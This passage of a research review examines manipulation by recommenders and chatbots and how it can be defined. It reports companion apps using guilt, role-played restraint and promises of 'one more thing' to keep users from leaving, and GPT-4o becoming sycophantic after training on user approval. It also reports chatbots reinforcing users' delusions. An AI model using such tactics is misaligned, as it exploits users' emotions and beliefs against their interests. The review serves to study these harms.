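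The design depends on plan B being clearly worse when it has no hint. Political opinions and emotional decisions rarely have such a clear standard, although researchers can test whether an influence on them persists after disclosure or time to reflect.

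## Evidence from deployed recommenders and chatbots

People use deployed recommenders and chatbots for years and with real stakes, which laboratory tasks can't reproduce. But outside researchers rarely control these products or know what their owners optimise. Few studies find more than one of three things: that users are worse off, that the product caused this, or that the company's training rewarded it.

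### Social media use that people want to limit

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people use social media more than they want to. The experiment, run in 2020, had two interventions and included about 2,000 American adults and six major platforms. One intervention temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. The other let people limit their own future screen time. Offering these limits reduced use substantially, although someone with perfect self-control would not need them.

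Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. By that estimate, people who average 100 minutes a day would average 69 without those problems. If 31% of the items in Kleinberg and colleagues' example were unwanted, a user who wanted 5 would watch about 7, and their net utility would fall from 5 to 2.75.

The experiment also suggests that people pay too little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users stay away from a platform that would leave them worse off, but people who underestimate these problems may still join.

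The 31% comes from comparing actual use with the use the model predicts for people without self-control problems. It doesn't measure the effect of recommendation algorithms, because that would require comparing use of the same platforms with and without ranked feeds. Messages from friends could be just as hard to resist as a ranked feed.

### What an engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without having seen the ranked feed first.

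The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Participant's feelings about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
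| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that users spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Yet for political tweets, that feed was worse at showing them what they said they wanted. Across all tweets it was slightly better, so the audit doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking mostly shows people things they would rather not see.

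Stated preferences also have problems as a welfare standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The algorithm's earlier recommendations also affect the chronological feed used as the baseline, because users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

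### Whether feeds change people's views

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may fade. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. They detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation, even though the change altered the political content people saw and reduced engagement. Studies of YouTube also weakened the theory that its recommendations lead people to extremism, by finding that many viewers reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites.

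*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about null results from switching an algorithm off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Some had to switch feeds, while others stayed on the one they already used. The table shows the effects of switching in percentage points.

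| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't restore the feed or the opinions that users would have had without it, and an experiment that only switches it off can miss a shift the algorithm caused earlier.

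The study is good evidence that a deployed recommender can change what people think. The effects were modest, and they come from the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed and may differ from most users. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party, so the results don't match the polarisation in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

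It also isn't evidence of user tampering, because an algorithm that only predicted which posts would get clicks could have changed people's views as a side effect.

Engagement may not depend on hostile content. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts down Twitter users' feeds didn't reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

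Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app and checked the replies for six tactics, such as guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint.

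Five of the six apps used at least one tactic in an average of 37.4% of replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot to measure the effects on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to it for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones.

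| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

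Curiosity helped explain the effect of the last reply, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of users repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite to the chatbot.

These replies resemble the late-night countdown because they come just as someone is about to stop. The neutral goodbye provides a baseline, and the user's stated wish to leave is a plausible welfare standard. But the measured loss is only a minute or so of the user's time, and people sometimes have good reason to change their minds. Even a perfectly rational user might stay to hear one more thing if it could be important. A reply that offers one more thing exploits the user only if the chatbot has nothing worthwhile to add, and the experiment didn't measure whether it did.

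The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, may not drive users away. In another experiment, people rated how likely they would be to stop using an app after seeing one of these replies. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply and 74 for the role-played restraint, but only 43 for the promise of one more thing. A company that dropped only the tactics customers objected to would probably keep this one.

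The five apps that used these tactics all sell premium features, and some also show advertisements, so they have a financial reason to prolong conversations. That motive isn't evidence that anyone trained them to resist goodbyes, since their models could have learned clingy dialogue from fiction, for example. Flourish's result fits the financial explanation, but Flourish is a single app and differs from the others in several ways.

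### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback

Companies rarely disclose what they reward a chatbot for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an exception, and explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

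The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that user feedback amplified the problem by favouring agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI had compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers thought the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it partly judged the model by the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

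The rollback is unusually direct evidence about optimisation because OpenAI identified a reward and connected it to the behaviour. It fits the finding from training on simulated feedback that approval can reinforce harmful replies. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't report a comparison of models trained with and without the ratings or estimate how many users the update harmed.

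### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left value judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared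 with under 1% of those about software.

Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion and then built on its emphatic agreement. Users also often asked for moral verdicts or complete scripts to follow, so much of the lost autonomy came from responses they had requested.

The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs also got a higher share, but those in which users had acted against their values, and often expressed regret, did not. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory, since people can't penalise a harm they don't notice.

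A reward based directly on these ratings could therefore encourage disempowering replies. Anthropic also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering behaviour, then selected the replies that the model scored highest. However, this did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

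The problems became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued, on average, for more than twice as long as after other messages.

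This could mean that such messages keep people talking, or that people already absorbed in a conversation prompt them. The study included only people with reported harm and evidence of delusions, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether chatbots responded differently to unharmed users.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tries to separate the chatbot's influence on the user from the user's influence on the chatbot by estimating how each message affects later ones. The chatbot's strongest influence was on its own later messages, and its influence on the user lasted longer than the user's influence on it. This suggests a chatbot can sustain a delusional conversation by building on its own earlier statements, as well as by echoing the user.

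*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a model in which a sycophantic chatbot can make a perfectly rational user confident in something false. So even a clearly false belief doesn't show that a chatbot exploited bad reasoning.

### What researchers can't observe from outside

A transcript can't show what someone would have believed without the chatbot. A user who comes to believe in a conspiracy might otherwise have found it on a forum, or talked to a friend and dropped the idea. Transcripts also rarely reveal a person's deeper values, which is why *Who's in Charge?* mostly measures the potential for harm. Its researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who later regretted their actions but never told Claude. They consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound.

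Companies also control much of researchers' access to these systems. Anthropic's data came from its own product, Moore and colleagues relied on volunteers, and Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help only because X let users choose their feed. Independent research avoids some of the concerns about working with a platform, but independent researchers usually cannot inspect or change the system's training.

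That limitation matters most when asking whether optimising for a reward causes harm. A company could test this by training two otherwise identical systems, one with the reward and one without it, and randomly assigning users to them. It would then have to measure something other than clicks or approval, such as whether users' beliefs were accurate or whether they later endorsed their decisions. If only the system with the reward harmed users, the reward would be the cause, whether or not anyone at the company had wanted the harm.

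Field researchers are only beginning to measure whether a chatbot's behaviour affects the results it is meant to achieve. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared a chatbot's conversations with its instructions and tested whether sycophancy undermined those results. The researchers knew of no earlier field study that had measured this for a deployed chatbot of that kind.

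## How the formal definitions compare with philosophical accounts of manipulation

Even with complete training records, we couldn't determine whether a product manipulates people without deciding what manipulation is, and philosophers have several rival accounts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats which influences are manipulative and when and why manipulation is wrong as separate questions, whereas a formal definition based on welfare loss uses a single number for both.

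### What philosophers think manipulation is

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to define without covering too little or too much. If bypassing reason means leaving it out entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything in daily life counts as manipulation, because someone facing a guilt trip or constant nagging can still think about what to do. If it means any influence other than rational argument, then dressing smartly for an interview counts as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the case of testimony. People often believe a credible source without consciously deliberating, but a friend who tells them when the last train leaves isn't manipulating them.

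Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulators don't have to bypass or subvert reason. Some do interfere with it, such as officials who frighten the public before proposing a law that increases their own power. Others only exploit an existing flaw in people's reasoning. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment can truthfully tell her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive.

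Gorin's hardest cases involve no flaw in the victim's reasoning. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and prepares by giving her only sound arguments and sensible advice. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming wins by arguing persuasively for other policies that are popular and, Gorin supposes, correct. Gorin thinks the friend and the voters are manipulated, even though they respond properly to good reasons.

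If Gorin is right, no measure of how badly people reason can detect every case of manipulation, because a manipulator who cares only about results will use good reasons whenever they work best. Some people will object that the would-be liar was only preparing to manipulate his friend.

A different account makes secrecy essential. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is completely open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear until she feels so guilty that she cancels,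 even though she may know exactly what he is doing.

Klenk also points out that requiring secrecy has an odd consequence, which is that influence stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it. This gives victims some of the responsibility for preventing manipulation, and encourages governments to educate users instead of restraining companies.

Robert Noggle's early account treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, as when a belief is false or guilt is excessive. Nagging and emotional blackmail don't fit this account well, since they often involve no trick. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation more broadly as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Pressure then qualifies if it gets people to act against their own better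 judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works this way. A parent who gives in to a nagging child may correctly judge that an hour's peace is worth the price of an ice cream.

It is also unclear whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Janice's father thinks that extreme guilt is appropriate, so by his own standards he isn't leading her into a mistake. Werner (2024) argues that an account based on the influencer's ideals can't ignore whether those ideals are valid. If the account uses the correct standards instead, the modeller again has to decide what those standards are.

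Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, an intimidated patient agrees to take a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. This account leaves out tricks that involve no pressure, and most of its supporters claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

Kenton and colleagues' definition joins several accounts of manipulation with "or". Klenk objects that such definitions don't explain what the different kinds of manipulation have in common, and that a remedy for one kind may not work on another. For instance, a disclaimer can expose a hidden motive, but it doesn't relieve pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions covers every case, and that influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to different degrees, with no sharp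 boundary.

In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The manipulator need not be malicious or secretive. The main difficulty is that this definition covers so many people, including many parents of small children and officials who use defaults to improve people's choices. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a neutral term, so deciding whether a case is wrong takes a separate argument. A regulator would therefore need more than this definition to decide what to ban.

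### A test based on a rational counterpart

The bounded-rationality models suggest another test. It is a reconstruction of what they have in common, not a definition taken from any one of them: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it would fail on a fully rational version of the person. This rational counterpart has the person's preferences, options and evidence, but draws the right conclusions, makes no random errors and acts on its own judgement. The test can be written as a score:

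Score = change in the person's chance of complying − change in the counterpart's chance of complying

The late-night countdown raises the viewer's chance of continuing from 0.12 to 0.73. The rational counterpart recognises that the added appeal is an illusion and stops either way, so the score is 0.61. If the added 1.5 is real enjoyment that the viewer hadn't expected, the countdown raises the counterpart's chance of continuing from 0 to 1. The score is then −0.39, because the viewer responds less to a good reason than the counterpart does.

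The test can detect manipulation that isn't hidden. In another of Gorin's examples, which Klenk uses against the secrecy requirement, someone openly offers drinks to a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping that a relapse will keep her from being promoted. The test identifies this as manipulation because a counterpart with perfect self-control would refuse the drinks.

But the counterpart, like the ideal Bayesian in the test for truthful senders, has to know how the influencer chooses what to say, or the test would miss a convincing lie. It can't also know all the facts, because then it would learn nothing from what anyone told it.

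The test also misses influence that works by changing people's real circumstances. If a subscription costs $3 and cancelling it takes an hour, a rational customer may keep paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case in which a man fakes a suicide attempt so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her, although a fully rational psychiatrist would also have admitted him.

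Another weakness is that the test can count accurate information as slightly manipulative when the person chooses noisily, as when the weak forensic test led the noisy judge to convict more often.

### Six cases

The following cases show where the definitions disagree. In all but the last, the influencer gains if the person complies.

- *Honest argument:* A chatbot gives a user sound arguments about the treatment of farm animals. The user comes to care about animals and gives up meat, but misses it.
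- *Guilt trip:* Janice's father gets her to cancel her trip.
- *Helpful default:* An employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they opt out. One of them would have forgotten to enrol, and is later glad of the money.
- *Trusted testimony:* A pharmacist with a good record correctly warns a customer not to combine two medicines. The customer believes it without further thought.
- *Selective truth:* A shop shows only the good reviews of some poor headphones. The reviews are genuine, but customers who assume they are typical buy the headphones and regret it.
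- *Random system:* Another shop shows five genuine reviews at random. By chance, one customer sees only good reviews of poor headphones, buys them and regrets it.

The first table applies the rational-counterpart test and four simplified formal definitions. The causal definition requires an incentive to influence the person's decision. The preference-shift definition requires a change in preferences that wouldn't have happened under the baseline, and the welfare-loss definition requires that the person end up worse off than under the baseline. The persuasion definition requires information that leaves people worse off, on average, than no information would.

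| Case | Rational counterpart | Causal | Preference shift | Welfare loss | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | Yes, if the counterpart's values are fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes by the old values, no by the new ones | Doesn't apply |
| Guilt trip | Yes, if she gives guilt too much weight | Yes | Only if guilt counts as a change in preferences | Yes, if going was better for her | Doesn't apply |
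| Helpful default | Yes | Yes | No | No | Doesn't apply |
| Trusted testimony | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selective truth | Yes, if the counterpart knows how the shop picks reviews | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random system | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The second table applies the philosophical accounts to the same cases.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Mistake | Pressure | Carelessness |
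|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | No | No | No | No | Only if the chatbot would have used anything that worked |
| Guilt trip | Disputed | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or she acts against her better judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful default | Yes | Yes, if staff don't notice it | No | No | Yes |
| Trusted testimony | Yes | No | No | No | Only if the pharmacist would have said anything that worked |
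| Selective truth | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random system | No | No | No | No | No |

The causal definition treats the first five cases alike because it doesn't depend on how the influence works. Adding a formal intent condition would change little, since all five influencers could be acting to get the person to comply. The condition is useful for excluding accidents, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives the same reason for including intent in a legal definition. The welfare-loss definition can't exclude the random shop because it depends only on the result.

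### Reasons and causes

The formal definitions do worst on the honest argument. The philosophical accounts all allow for an honest argument that isn't manipulation, but the preference-shift definition always counts this one as manipulation. The measured change would be the same if months of misleading videos had led the user to care about animals. The rational-counterpart test has a related problem because the standard rational agent has fixed values, so an argument that works by changing values can't persuade it.

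The philosopher Claudia Mills, whom both Gorin and the Stanford Encyclopedia quote, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Most formal models represent only the causal role of reasons. They treat a message as anything that changes the probability of a belief or a choice, and treat two messages with the same effects as interchangeable.

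Bayes' rule offers a partial solution for factual beliefs. A modeller can compare how much a person's belief changed in response to evidence with how much it should have changed under Bayes' rule, as in the case of the judge who counts a repeated report as new evidence. Values have no equivalent rule, so a modeller who let the counterpart's values change would have to decide which arguments ought to change them, and by how much.

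The guilt trip raises the same difficulty. If Janice loves her parents, their fear is a real reason not to go, and her counterpart might cancel too. Whether she made a mistake depends on how much their fear should matter to her, and we can't tell that from her choice. Philosophers haven't settled this either. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons such accounts mean, since moral reasons, self-interest and a person's own view of the matter can conflict.

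Gorin's would-be liar is even harder to capture in a model based on how well people reason, because his friend is right to believe what he tells her and benefits from it. The causal definition applies because he gains from her trust, but an honest adviser who hopes for repeat business has the same incentive. The would-be liar differs in that he plans to lie to her, so a model that distinguishes the two has to include what the influencer would do with someone's trust after earning it.

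### What the person knows

A model could measure covertness by how much disclosure changes a person's response. For example, customers who learn that a shop hides its bad reviews will probably discount the good ones. Smith and colleagues' experiment compared people who saw labels disclosing a chatbot's tactics and aim with people who did not.

The modeller still has to decide what to disclose. Klenk asks whether the hidden element is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the message. People can know one and not another. The late-night viewer may realise that the app wants them to keep watching, but not that it picked the preview because similar users found it hard to resist. If the hidden element is that an AI system wrote the message, every unlabelled AI message would be manipulative, including an accurate weather forecast.

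Even a good measure of covertness would miss the manipulation by Janice's father, who hides nothing. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman consider covertness a good proxy for manipulation because they expect the two to increase together on average, but they warn that relying on it can backfire.

### Manipulation for someone's own good

The rational-counterpart test counts the helpful default as manipulation because the default makes no difference to the counterpart, who would enrol anyway. Supporters of such defaults will think this is a mistake. An obvious fix is to count only influences that lead people to choices their counterparts wouldn't make. The test would then exclude the default but still count the countdown as manipulation.

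The repaired test also has a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Suppose he does it by playing on her emotions, without telling her anything false. His action may well be justified, but helping her without manipulation would have been better, if he could have done so. Neither the repaired test nor the welfare-loss definition can explain why, because Tonya does what her counterpart would do and is better off for it.

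The original test counts Irving's influence as manipulation, but it also counts the default. In both cases, something that wouldn't affect a rational person moves a real one towards the choice a rational person would make. If the probabilities and payoffs are the same, no score based only on them can distinguish the two cases, just as no objective could distinguish Bob from Diana.

According to Renzo, Irving's action is wrong because a manipulator chooses an end and uses another person's ability to respond to reasons as a means to it. This is true even when the end is the person's own happiness, because the manipulator doesn't treat the person as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. To capture this, a formal model would have to record who chose the end and what the person had agreed to, which payoffs alone don't show.

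Alternatively, the original test may be right and the default may be manipulative, though harmless. Defenders of defaults often reply that an employer has to choose some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle someone to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The analogy shows only that unavoidable influence can be misused, since the push harms the rival and the default helps the employee.

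Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. If so, a modeller would need a list of people's rights but no separate penalty for manipulation.

### A warning sign instead of a definition

Modellers can reply that they don't need to capture the concept exactly. According to Klenk, Kenton and colleagues choose a broad definition because covering more kinds of influence makes the resulting design safer. Carroll and colleagues similarly use distance from their safe shifts as a warning sign. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, also argues that a rough definition is enough if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

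This is a good answer to many of the counterexamples. A smoke alarm that goes off when someone burns toast is still useful. But false alarms also cause problems, and Klenk warns that too broad a definition can overburden designers with requirements. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 replies from a chatbot are manipulative, and that a test detects 90% of them but also flags 20% of the others. It will flag 235 replies, only 45 of them manipulative. That may be good enough for choosing which replies a person should read, but not for deciding which ones to penalize.

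The reply also works only for false positives. A conservative warning sign can include harmless influence, but it shouldn't miss much manipulation. The rational-counterpart test misses difficult cancellation procedures, and the hidden-influence account misses open guilt trips, so neither is conservative.

Another problem is that a system trained against the warning sign may learn forms of manipulation that the sign doesn't detect. This happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the training data for their booking assistant.

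### Whether carelessness fits an optimiser better than intent

Philosophical accounts of manipulation began with human manipulators, who have intentions. An optimiser may influence people in the same way without anyone planning it. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes software that tests versions of a website and automatically installs the one that works best. That version may exploit visitors even though the designer only wanted a good website.

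If manipulation requires an intention to cause a mistake, the software isn't manipulating its customers. It can still meet a formal definition of intent, because it may behave differently once a sale is guaranteed, but this shows only that it intends to sell, as an honest shop does too. Defining manipulation as carelessness captures what is missing, because the software's objective gives no weight to whether customers learn anything relevant to their choice.

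Suppose the software can show either a clear price comparison, which gets 30% of visitors to buy, or a false countdown, which gets 45%. It will show the countdown. If the comparison got 50% to buy, the software would show that instead, which would inform every visitor. On Klenk's account, the software would still be manipulating them, because it would have shown the comparison whether or not the comparison revealed any reasons. Gorin's presidential candidate chooses good arguments in the same way.

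To detect carelessness, Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the example, this test works when the countdown page sells better, but not when the comparison page does, because both aims then lead to the same page. An evaluator could instead vary how well each page sells and see whether the software switches. The sales it gives up to keep showing the comparison page would be a rough measure of how much weight it effectively gives to informing people, and would be zero for software that only maximises sales.

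Carelessness therefore describes an optimiser better than an intention to cause mistakes does, but it covers too many optimisers. Any system that selects messages only for their effect is careless, even if all its messages are excellent. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. The account also needs to explain more fully what it takes to reveal reasons. That is a smaller task than defining a person's whole welfare, but it still requires judging which facts and values bear on a decision.

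The account makes it easier to hold people responsible for what a system does. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, such as using the intentions of its designers or users. It also considers replacing intention with foreseeable harm, as in negligence law. Under that standard, a company that rewards its system for sales and never checks how the system achieves them could be at fault even if nobody there wanted to deceive anyone.

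The text of a conversation often can't show whether a system was careless. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder, as Klenk points out. Better evidence would come from the system's training objective, and from what it does when an informative message works less well than a misleading one.
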